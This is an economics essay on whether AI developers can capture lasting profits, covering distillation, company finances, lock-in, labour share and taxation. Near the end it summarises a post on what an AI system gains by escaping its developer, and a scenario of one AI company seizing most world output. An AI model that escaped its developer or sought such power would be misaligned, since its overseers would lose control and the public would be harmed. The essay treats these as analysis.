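Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Smaller developers can hire researchers from the leaders and reproduce their methods, but this closes little of the gap because the leaders can do the same to them.

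Training on a stronger model's answers, which developers call distillation, helps the smaller developers more. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. The method has limits. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on the same set but only 28.9% on problems from a harder competition, where R1 scored 79.8%.

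Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer match a range of abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has been roughly constant, which fits that estimate. The lag could grow if American companies pull further ahead in computing power or stop selling access to their best models. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may already be widening. But Baker wrote in August that Chinese models kept getting closer and were ahead in some areas.

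With a constant lag, a developer can charge a premium for its newest abilities but soon loses the premium on older ones. Its profits depend on how many customers need the newest model. Furman compares progress in AI to cars whose top speed rises from 200 to 1,000 miles an hour. Racing drivers will pay for the extra speed, but most people will be happy with last year's car.

### Can developers recover the cost of research?

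Fast imitation also gives each model little time to earn back its cost. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates whether GPT-5 did so. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it in December, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it.

During those four months, OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion. Running the models cost $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or roughly 30%. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit. In the four months before the release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. At $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months at the frontier to recover that spending, even with no other costs.

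Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that choosing four months of research is arbitrary. Some of that work also went into later models, which makes GPT-5's finances look worse than they were. The $4 billion includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing. Even if OpenAI had served only its paying customers and kept all of its revenue, its gross profit would have been about $4 billion, still less than the research cost.

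OpenAI's finances have improved since then, but the company remains far from profitable. It spent $2.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $2.09 in the third. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February and expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, which is small next to a quarterly loss of $10.9 billion.

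Anthropic's results are much better. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, after paying for all its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. Anthropic has therefore passed a harder test than the one GPT-5 failed, because its current revenue has to pay for research on larger models that it hasn't started to sell, while Sevilla and colleagues compared GPT-5's gross profit with research spending from before its release.

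One profitable year may not mean that profits will last, because research keeps getting more expensive. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would be about 80 times as high in five years. They see this as a trap, because a developer that stops spending to collect its profits soon falls behind.

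But rising costs also keep competitors out. Few companies could pay 80 times the current price, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves observe that Meta and xAI struggle to keep up despite almost unlimited resources. If only two or three developers remain, competition may not push their prices down to running costs. Sevilla and colleagues point out that small groups of sellers often earn high profits. Open-weight models would still limit what the developers could charge, but only for work those models can do.

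### What customers pay for a lead

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, and most of it came from the use of tokens rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Businesses that could have used a model at a tenth of the price paid Anthropic instead. This suggests that Baker is wrong to write that almost no one has any use for frontier models.

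Competitors haven't forced Anthropic's prices down much so far. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.4% of the roughly $17.6 billion in revenue it would otherwise have had. If prices fell by 3.4% every quarter, they would be 13% lower after a year, which is a slow decline for a technology whose running costs can fall several-fold in that time. The $600 million understates the pressure from competition because it excludes revenue lost when customers moved to Anthropic's smaller models or to another company.

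A lead can change hands quickly. In the same figures, OpenAI took in more than twice as much as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later Anthropic had 63% of the two companies' combined revenue. OpenAI also grew, but most of the new spending went to Anthropic. Anthropic could lose its lead just as quickly, and no developer has yet shown that it can stay profitable after rivals catch up.

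A developer might also build a lead that its rivals cannot close. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is for its models to improve themselves, and it believes it will lose to its rivals if they don't. Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat such self-improvement as the extreme case of learning from experience protecting a developer from competition. Narayanan and Kapur, however, think a sudden and decisive lead is highly implausible.

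Even a small chance of very large profits can affect a company's share price, which is one reason Furman doesn't call AI a bubble. Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion in early December. A 5% chance of being worth $44 trillion would justify that price even if the company were worth nothing otherwise. If the discount rate exceeded cash-flow growth by 5 percentage points, a $44 trillion valuation would require $2.2 trillion of free cash flow a year. That is 1.7% of world GDP, a huge amount for one company but much less than taking over the economy. Furman is also cautious because he called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000%.

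### Who profits from scarce computing power?

An AI developer with no spare computing power gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, because it can't serve the customers it would win. A shortage of computing power can therefore keep prices well above running costs, even when models are nearly identical.

But the shortage also makes computing more expensive for developers. Anthropic spent 71 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2026, according to Webull's *Anthropic's IPO*. That fell to 48 cents in the second quarter, then rose to 58 cents in the third. Anthropic blamed the rise mainly on $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, about half of its computing bill for the quarter. Some of what customers paid for scarce computing therefore went to the owners of the computers.

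An earlier report by PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50% to justify its May valuation of $965 billion, and that its fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if the margin were below 35%. Anthropic's third-quarter gross margin would have been about 42% if all its computing had gone to serving customers. The true margin is higher because some of the computing went to research. That is high enough for now, but justifying the May valuation also requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and investors have since more than doubled the valuation.

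Anthropic is responding to the shortage by securing computing years ahead. Its November filing lists about $895 billion of spending commitments, most of them for computing and infrastructure. If computing stays scarce, these contracts will give Anthropic lower costs than rivals that have to buy at short notice. If computing becomes plentiful, AI prices will fall and Anthropic will still owe the money. Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient software to end the shortage eventually.

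### Lock-in and finished work

Narayanan and Kapur think developers can avoid price competition by selling products that customers find hard to leave. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers spent an average of $2.2 million each in the year to September. Suppose moving to a rival would cost one of these customers $3 million for retraining staff, testing and rebuilding its software. If the customer plans three years ahead, Anthropic can charge it almost $1 million a year more than the rival would without losing it.

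Switching costs build up as an AI system accumulates documents, conversation history and custom procedures. They could become very large if companies adopt "digital workers", agents that take part in a team's everyday work. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Such an agent could learn things about a company that nobody has written down, and the company would lose that knowledge if it switched.

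Contracts that commit a customer to several years of spending also discourage switching. So do habits, as when user protests forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. When work is hard to judge, as writing is, buyers may also stay with a supplier they trust because they can't easily tell whether a cheaper one is as good.

So far the evidence for lock-in is modest. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's business customers as stickier than consumer subscribers, but many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contract. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed to attract the kind of outside developers whose software keeps people using Windows. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that companies also tend to keep their data in their own systems and usually forbid AI developers to train on it. And AI models are good at rewriting software, so they may make switching cheaper.

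Developers would not keep all the profit from even strong lock-in, because they would compete to win customers first. If locking in a customer is worth an extra $3 million, competing developers should be willing to offer up to $3 million in discounts to win it. Selling at a loss now can therefore be a sensible investment, but it gives customers much of the later profit in advance.

A developer could also charge for results, for example by taking a fee for each customer complaint its agent resolves or a percentage of the money the agent saves. This would tie the price to the value of the work instead of the cost of tokens. But if another developer's agent resolves complaints equally well, that developer can charge less, and the price war starts again. Results are also hard to measure. A developer paid per complaint might close complaints without resolving them, and a customer might combine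 several problems into one complaint. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect this kind of pricing to work only after a developer has become part of its customers' operations.

Competition can also limit what AI firms earn by taking a share of a customer's sales, such as a royalty on a drug that AI helped to design. The drug company has the trial data, the relationships with regulators and the sales force. If several AI developers could help find the molecule, the drug company can choose the one that asks for the smallest royalty.

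### Complementary assets

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often lose out in this way. An invention usually needs other things to earn money, such as factories, distribution, repair services or a trusted brand. Teece called these complementary assets. If rivals can copy the invention but can't easily obtain one of these assets, whoever owns that asset can demand most of the profit. An asset that many companies can supply, such as ordinary office space, gives its owner no such power.

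His best-known example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training, maintenance and quick repairs. General Electric already had the staff to provide them and an established customer base, and it took the lead with its own scanner. By 1980 EMI needed rescuing, even though its chief engineer had won a Nobel Prize the year before. Garicano and Saa-Requejo attribute EMI's failure to having to reinvest all its scanner revenue to stay ahead. Both explanations could apply to AI developers, which have to keep spending on research and depend on other companies for chips, data centres and often customers.

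Chips are the clearest case of a scarce complementary asset. Nvidia needs advanced manufacturing from the Taiwanese company TSMC. AI chips are set to use 90% of TSMC's capacity in one advanced process in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have contracts for this capacity that a new competitor could not quickly match. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Nvidia and TSMC could charge even more today but keep prices lower to help the market grow.

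The evidence for lasting profits is stronger for chips than for any other part of the AI supply chain, but Nvidia still faces risks. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue, and several design their own chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. It has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than nine months of revenue and would be hard to cut if orders fell. Cheap models aren't necessarily a threat to Nvidia, because they encourage people to use more chips. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models.

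Cloud companies are in a more mixed position. The weakest are the neoclouds, which borrow money to buy chips and rent them out but have little else to offer. *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* (Baker, 2026) reports that the interest rate on the long-term debt of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, passed 16% in October. At that rate, a $10 billion data centre built entirely with borrowed money would have to earn $1.6 billion a year just to pay the interest.

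Krugman warns that investors value the hyperscalers as future Microsofts when they may turn out like WorldCom, the telecommunications company that went bankrupt in 2002. The WorldCom comparison suits neoclouds better, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon have other profitable businesses and already sell to most large companies. Microsoft can include its Copilot assistant in office software that customers already buy, and Google can do the same with Gemini, which makes it hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to compete on price. The hyperscalers also profit from renting computers to developers and selling their models. Their existing customers give them a good chance of earning lasting profits from AI, although they may still have spent too much on data centres.

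Companies that sell applications benefit when model developers undercut one another, because models are one of an application company's main costs. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because replacing it is disruptive. Model developers are now moving into applications with better models than established software firms have, but those firms have the customers and the data. Investors have pushed down software share prices, but it is too early to tell which side will win.

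Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the benefit to go to companies that reorganise their work around AI, because the quality of the model often isn't what holds an organisation back. For example, a tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but officials must still justify each decision in law and handle the appeals. Such changes can be slow. The American government began spending $27 billion on digital records in hospitals in 2009, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling in those records. The companies that manage such changes will mostly be banks, manufacturers and retailers, whose profits don't count towards θ.

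## Could AI firms collect the income now paid to workers?

The strongest case for very large AI valuations starts from wages, because businesses spend far more on workers than on software. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, says in Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026) that about two thirds of all output goes to labour. Other economists put this labour share nearer 60%, which would mean that the world's workers earn about $77 trillion a year.

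To justify their combined value of $16.3 trillion at an r − g of 5%, the six companies valued earlier need about $0.8 trillion of free cash flow a year, which is only 1% of the world's wages. If AI firms could turn a tenth of wages into free cash flow, they would have $7.7 trillion a year and be worth $154 trillion at the same r − g.

### How large could the market be?

Jensen Huang made a version of this argument at a conference of the Milken Institute (2025). Ordinary information technology is a tool that a person has to operate, and Huang put the size of that industry at about $1 trillion. An AI system can do the work itself, as a "digital robot", so he counted its market as part of the $100 trillion world economy.

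Huang's forecast of a $500 trillion world economy, which SpaceDaily reported in December 2025, has no date, and its effect on valuations depends on the date. If output kept growing 4% a year from its 2026 level, including inflation, it would pass $500 trillion in about 2061 even without a boost from AI. The earlier valuations already assume that growth rate, so reaching $500 trillion in 2061 would not raise them. Output would have to grow 7% a year to get there in 20 years, or 14.6% a year to get there in ten.

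Huang has also predicted that computing's share of world GDP will grow a hundredfold, according to GMT Eight's *Jensen Huang In‑Depth Interview* (2026). The $1 trillion of AI investment that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2026 is about 0.78% of world GDP. A hundred times that share would be 78%, leaving 22% for food, housing and everything else.

Korinek estimates that only 10% to 20% of the economy consists of purely cognitive work, and that the rest needs at least some physical action. If that holds worldwide, AI without robots could take over whole jobs that now pay roughly $8 trillion to $15 trillion a year, out of the $77 trillion paid to all workers.

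Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reached a similar figure by extrapolating Anthropic's revenue. That revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of $10 billion at the end of 2025. If the trend continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. With a 25% cash margin and an r − g of 5%, the company would then be worth $50 trillion.

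Larsen used the trend to estimate when AI would match people at all kinds of work, and thought growth would probably slow. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the first $100 billion looks possible. The rest of the path looks much less likely, because revenue that grew from $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year during 2028 would total about $3.9 trillion for that year, some 20 times the company's own forecast.

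A reply to Larsen pointed out that Anthropic's computing power would only about triple each year. For revenue to grow tenfold a year, each unit of computing would therefore have to bring in more than three times as much as the year before, while competition pushes prices down.

The extrapolation is also partly circular. A company can take in $10 trillion a year only if its AI does a large part of the world's work and customers cannot get that work much more cheaply elsewhere. Any reason to doubt either condition is also a reason to doubt that the trend will continue.

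### Why the wage bill is not the revenue available

Valuing AI's work at the wages it replaces would be a mistake, because the price of that work can fall once AI does it. In Korinek's example, AI produces a $100,000 consulting study for $5,000, and the supplier may collect only the $5,000.

Suppose employers pay $1 trillion a year in wages for a task, and AI can do the same amount of work at a cost of $100 billion, including a normal return on the computers. The AI supplier's earnings depend on the price it can charge.

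| Price | Revenue | Profit | Customers' saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the wage | almost $1 trillion | almost $900 billion | almost nothing |
| Twice the cost | $200 billion | $100 billion | $800 billion |
| Equal to the cost | $100 billion | none | $900 billion |

In all three cases workers lose $1 trillion of wages, but only a monopolist collects most of it. Even with a 50% profit margin, where the price is twice the cost, the supplier's profit is a tenth of the old wage bill.

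Even a monopolist might not get the full $900 billion, because the displaced workers can compete on price too. If they offered to do their old jobs for 40% less, the monopolist could charge at most $600 billion, which would reduce its profit to $500 billion.

Some of the developer's costs may be profits for other AI firms. Under the earlier guess about where Anthropic's money goes, Nvidia would keep about 40% of what a developer spends on computing. If the developer spent the whole $100 billion on computing and charged only enough to cover its costs, AI firms as a group could still earn $40 billion, provided Nvidia kept its pricing power.

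Revenue can also come close to the wage bill when AI is barely cheaper than people. If the work cost $950 billion with AI instead of $100 billion, the supplier would have to charge between $950 billion and $1 trillion, for a profit of at most $50 billion. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti find that when automation happens gradually, firms switch from workers to machines just as the two cost the same. Productivity therefore rises only after the switch, as the machines keep improving, and who gets that gain depends on competition.

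### What if people buy more?

The discussion so far has assumed that the amount of work stays the same. People usually buy more of a service when it gets cheaper, and the price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how much more. If the price falls to a fraction p of the old one and the elasticity is constant, the amount people buy becomes p^(−ε) times as large. At an elasticity of 1, an 80% price cut makes people buy five times as much, so their total spending doesn't change. A price cut reduces total spending if the elasticity is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1.

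| Elasticity | Amount of work bought | Revenue at twice the cost | Profit at twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | $0.20 trillion | $0.10 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | $0.45 trillion | $0.22 trillion |
| 1 | 5 times as much | $1.00 trillion | $0.50 trillion |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as much | $2.24 trillion | $1.12 trillion |

So profit could exceed the old wage bill too. With an elasticity of 1.5, a monopolist would maximize profit by charging three times its cost and would earn about $1.2 trillion, more than the workers ever did. But if competition held the price at cost, revenue would reach $3.2 trillion and firms would earn no profit above the normal return. Blockworks' *The incredible, incomprehensible, possibly impossible world of trillion-dollar tech valuations* quotes the head of ChatGPT as seeing "near-infinite demand for intelligence". Even with that demand, AI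 firms would be profitable only if they could charge more than their costs.

Nobody knows how much demand for most of the work that AI might do would rise if its price fell. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that economists have no data on these elasticities for consumers. The response to lower prices has varied widely among past goods. When steam engines began to need less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal in total, but people don't buy much more insulin or food when they get cheaper. Patel thinks software is more like coal. Demand also responds more over decades than over a year or two, since businesses need time to find new uses.

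### Spending moves to what stays scarce

Automation can shrink an industry's share of the economy, as it did in farming. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas notes that about 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food abundant and cheap. People ate more, but not nearly enough to make up for the lower prices, and they spent the savings on other things.

Suppose that people spend $50 of every $100 on things that AI can make and $50 on care, teaching and other services from people. AI cuts the price of the first group by 90%, and people buy three times as much of it. They now spend $15 on it, which leaves $85 for services. The first group's share of spending has fallen from 50% to 15%, even though its output has tripled. If the number of people offering services hasn't changed, much of the extra $35 goes into their pay.

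Services that are hard to automate become more expensive relative to other goods and services, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A school, for example, has to pay its teachers enough to keep them from taking better jobs elsewhere, even though each one teaches no more children than before. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than 75% of the historical shift between industries to people wanting different things as they grew richer, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

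Imas expects much of the money to go to what he calls the relational sector, where customers care that a person did the work. Starbucks has had the technology to automate its cafés for years, but it is hiring more baristas after deciding that cutting staff was a mistake. In an experiment with art prints, participants valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21% more. Art buyers may not be typical, though. Imas predicts only that workers' share of income won't fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

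Workers can also profit from doing the last human step in an automated process. If AI does nine tenths of a lawyer's job, clients may want many more contracts, and each still needs somebody to check it and take responsibility. The remaining tenth of the job could then be worth more than it is today.

This dependence on the slowest step also limits growth. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, producing anything requires many tasks, and the weakest links limit total output. Suppose, as a simple case, that all tasks have to grow together, and that AI makes a fraction s of them free while the workers who did them move to the rest. Output can then rise to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If s is 10% to 20%, Korinek's range for purely cognitive work, output rises by 11% to 25%. To raise output from $128 trillion to Huang's $500 trillion, s would have to be about 74%, which is far beyond that range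 and would require a great many robots to do physical work.

### Could people keep finding new uses for AI?

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research institute Epoch, thinks spending on machine-made things will stay high. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. Knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, the economist might have expected people to get enough of these and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending.

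The history of computing supports both sides. The total number of transistors in computer chips has grown by a factor of trillions. But Patel cites research by Charles Jones (of Jones and Tonetti) finding that computing's share of the economy has been falling. Trammell describes this as a gloomy version of Moore's law, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it.

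The AI boom has reversed that. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, costs more than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. Both are signs that demand is keeping up with supply for now, but they come from a period of shortage, and much of the spending is investment that has yet to pay off.

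Trammell adds that investment can keep demand for machines high even when people have all the goods they want, because some people may still want ever more factories or spacecraft. If those people save more than everyone else, they end up owning most of the wealth, and their spending shapes the economy. That would favour AI firms more than an economy in which much of the income goes to human workers such as teachers.

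### If machines could do everything

When production needs both capital and labour, adding machines usually raises wages. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that this protected workers in the past. A second hammer is of little use without a second worker, so extra hammers made workers more valuable. They think labour's share of income will fall towards zero once machines can replace workers.

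A formal version of this appears in the work of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who is also on Anthropic's advisory council, assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power. Let Q be the world's computing power, L the number of workers, and α the computing power needed to replace one of them. If computers do at least some of every kind of work, output is

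Y = A(Q + αL)

where A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker adds as much as α units of computing would, so the wage is Aα, and labour's share of output is αL/(Q + αL). As Q grows, the wage stays the same and the share falls towards zero. Restrepo also allows for jobs that the economy can grow without, such as some arts and crafts. People may keep those jobs, but they cannot earn more than it would cost to replace them.

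The labour share could take years to fall. Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times today's computing power. Labour's share would still be almost 100% at first, and would fall to half after 10 to 15 years if computing power tripled every year. An AI system may need far less computing than a brain to do somebody's job, in which case the share would fall much sooner.

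In this model, owners of computers get rich without taking the wages that workers now receive. Total wages end up at least as high as before AI, because if they were lower, some workers could earn more by leaving and producing things among themselves in the old way. Nearly all the growth goes to capital. For example, if output rose to $500 trillion and wages stayed at $77 trillion, capital would receive 85% of all income.

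Wages could still fall if people and machines competed for something in limited supply. Workers who left the AI economy would need land and energy, and they might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand such supplies, so he expects the effect to be limited.

No industry has come close to full automation. Even in American computer and electronics manufacturing, Trammell says, capital receives only about half of the income once suppliers are included, because people do so much of the suppliers' work. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that debates about labour's share conflate separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. Wear matters a great deal for AI because owners must spend part of their capital income on replacing old chips.

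### Which owners of capital?

A rise in capital's share of income would not necessarily go to AI firms, because capital also includes farmland, power stations, mines, homes and other companies' factories. If capital received $423 trillion of a $500 trillion economy, half of that went into replacing and expanding equipment, and AI firms got a tenth of the rest, they would have about $21 trillion of free cash flow a year, or 4.2% of output.

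That would still be a very good result for shareholders. At an r − g of 5%, the firms would be worth about $420 trillion. If they reached that value in 20 years, its present value would be $75 trillion at a 9% discount rate, or $44 trillion at 12%, before subtracting whatever investors had to put in along the way. Someone who expects full automation within 20 years can therefore think today's prices are too low, even if they expect AI firms to capture only a small part of the gains.

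The tenth is an invented number, and in Restrepo's model AI developers get nothing. He treats advanced AI as a method for turning computing power into work. Everyone can use the method and markets are competitive, so the income goes to whoever owns the computers. If companies can freely build more computers, competition lowers the rent on them until owners earn only a normal return. The owners' total income would still be huge, but mostly because they had invested a huge amount.

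Larger profits go to owners of things that are hard to build more of. Suppose a gigawatt of electricity lets a data centre earn $12 billion a year, and everything else it needs costs $9 billion, including a normal return. Power normally costs $1 billion, which leaves the data centre an extra $2 billion. If power is scarce, companies competing for it will pay as much as $3 billion, and the extra $2 billion goes to the power company. AI firms can avoid this by owning power plants or signing long contracts before prices rise.

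Land could gain in the same way, especially near cheap power. But Patel expects housing to do poorly compared with other capital, because a home's value depends largely on being close to other people, and that closeness does little to help anyone build or run AI.

Imas contrasts electricity, where users kept most of the benefit, with social media, where the platforms kept most of it. AI could follow either pattern, and Imas thinks much depends on whether open-weight models stay close behind the leaders, so that everyone soon has the same abilities.

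*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) makes the opposite assumption and treats an advanced model as a valuable trade secret. Mark Xu, who wrote the post from interviews with Carl Shulman, asks how much power an AI system could gain by escaping from its developer. He compares the system to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund. The employee may have only $100 million in the bank, but knows the fund's trading strategies, which could be worth closer to 10% of the fund.

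In Xu's example, a company spends $1 trillion training a model, and a monopoly on the model is worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion. If a rival obtained a copy, competition would cut the total profit in half, and the rival would win 10% to 50% of the market. Xu concludes that the copy is worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the rival. The lower figure is right, but 50% of half of $3 trillion is only $750 billion, so the upper figure seems to leave out the halving of profit.

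Xu argues that if such models eventually did most of the world's work, the secret would be worth a noticeable part of the world's wealth. This assumes that profits largely survive competition, and a reply under Xu's post concedes that they would not under perfect competition. A single stolen copy can also end the original developer's monopoly.

Xu also argues that shareholders might not earn extraordinary returns even if developers keep their profits. If investors can see the profits coming, they will compete to fund the training, which will push up chip prices and researchers' pay. Xu therefore expects a developer to get back perhaps three times what it spends on training a powerful model, but not 30 times. A company that spent $1 trillion might be worth $3 trillion, with some of the remaining value going to chipmakers and staff.

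### Could one company outgrow the world?

The most extreme possibility is that a single AI company produces more than everyone else combined. The research group Forethought discusses this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), after making a similar argument about countries. Forethought calls its ideas speculative and considers the outcome plausible but unlikely.

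Normally, two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But if machines can build more machines and do research, a larger economy might grow at a faster rate. Forethought uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

in which the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40. By the time the first has doubled to 120, the second has reached only 60. When the first reaches 600, the second is at 100, and the leader's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%.

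The leader has to begin with more than half of world output. Otherwise the others can trade with each other, act as one larger economy and outgrow the leader. They can also copy the leader's technology, an objection that Forethought finds fairly convincing. This objection is weaker against a company, because one company can control what it sells more easily than a country full of competing firms.

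To capture more than half of economic output, a company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get ahead by automating its own research, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. Forethought also mentions lobbying for favourable rules and sabotaging rivals. The company would then control almost all of the world's thinking power, adjusted for quality.

The company would still need factories, vehicles and robots. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, and the company could not afford to buy more than half of it. Forethought instead supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of equipment that can build copies of itself, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the equipment doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion in that time.

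Monthly doubling is the scenario's weakest assumption. Forethought itself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AI could do all human work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to $1.7 trillion in nine months and take almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Forethought later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if AI had first rapidly improved its own software.

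The company would also need to keep its monopoly. In Forethought's example, AI systems instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots. A monopolist could charge the factories almost everything the advice was worth, but competition between AI companies could leave most of the gains with the factory owners.

Furman's point about small chances of very large profits applies here. At an r − g of 5%, free cash flow equal to half of today's world output would be worth about $1,300 trillion, so even a one-in-500 chance of earning that would be worth about $2.6 trillion. But a company doubling its equipment every month would be reinvesting all its money and paying its owners nothing.

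The owners would also have to be able to collect the money. A company on this path would be building an industrial base that it could use to make weapons, and Forethought expects governments to have very strong reasons to stop it.

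## Could governments limit or take the profits?

Governments have limited profits far smaller than those a company would earn if it kept growing faster than the world economy. Shareholders own only what remains after tax and regulation, so the share of world output that AI firms can keep depends partly on politics.

The captured share θ is already net of tax, because taxes come out of revenue before free cash flow. To show the effect of a tax, write θ as (1 − t)b, where b is the share of GDP that AI firms would keep without the tax and t is the tax rate. Then

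V/Y = (1 − t)b/(r − g)

If b, r and g stay the same, a permanent 30% tax removes 30% of the firms' value. Raising an existing tax removes slightly more than the difference in rates. For example, going from 21% to 35% cuts what owners keep of each dollar from 79 cents to 65, a fall of 18%.

A temporary tax takes much less than a permanent one. A tax at rate t that lasts n years removes the fraction t × [1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))ⁿ] of a company's value, where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of profits. With r at 9% and g at 4%, an 80% tax that lasts five years removes only 17%. A company that expects no profit for its first ten years would lose nothing to that five-year tax.

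Investors can also mark down shares for a tax that doesn't exist yet. A one-in-four chance of a permanent 40% tax lowers value by 10%.

The tax could also reduce b by discouraging investment, especially if it taxes gains without offsetting losses. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten developers. Nine fail and one becomes worth $1.5 billion, so the investors make $500 million overall. A 50% tax on the winner's $1.4 billion gain leaves them with $800 million, less than the $1 billion they put in. If they could deduct their losses on the other nine, they would keep $1.25 billion and the investment would still be worthwhile.

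### What AI firms pay now

Congress has not enacted a general tax on AI profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax.

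The federal corporate income tax rate is 21%, but Gardner (2026) calculates in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9% on their $315 billion of American profits in 2025. Gardner thinks much of the gap comes from that year's tax law, which, among other things, lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it.

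That deduction mostly delays tax. A company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 of tax at once, instead of $4.20 a year for five years. At a 9% discount rate, the earlier saving is worth only about $3 more. Once investment stops growing, the deductions no longer exceed the profits from earlier purchases, and the delayed tax comes due. The 4.9% is therefore a poor guide to what these companies will pay over their lifetimes.

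The federal government takes a cut of some chip sales. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. If Nvidia paid the whole tariff, it would lose 37% of the operating profit it usually makes on a sale.

### How governments have limited profits before

Wartime governments took much larger shares through excess-profits taxes, which apply only to profit above a level the law treats as normal, such as a company's pre-war profit or a set return on its capital.

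| Excess-profits tax | Highest rate | Years in force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, First World War | 80% | 1915–1921 |
| United States, First World War | 80% | 1917–1921 |
| Britain, Second World War | 100% | 1939–1946 |
| United States, Second World War | 95% | 1940–1945 |
| United States, Korean War | 30% | 1950–1953 |

These wartime taxes encouraged waste, because at a 95% rate an extra dollar of advertising costs the owners only 5 cents. All of them ended within three years after the fighting stopped, but peacetime taxes can last longer than governments first intend. In 2022 Britain introduced a 25% levy on oil and gas profits that was due to expire in 2025. By late 2024 it had raised the rate to 38% and extended the levy to 2030.

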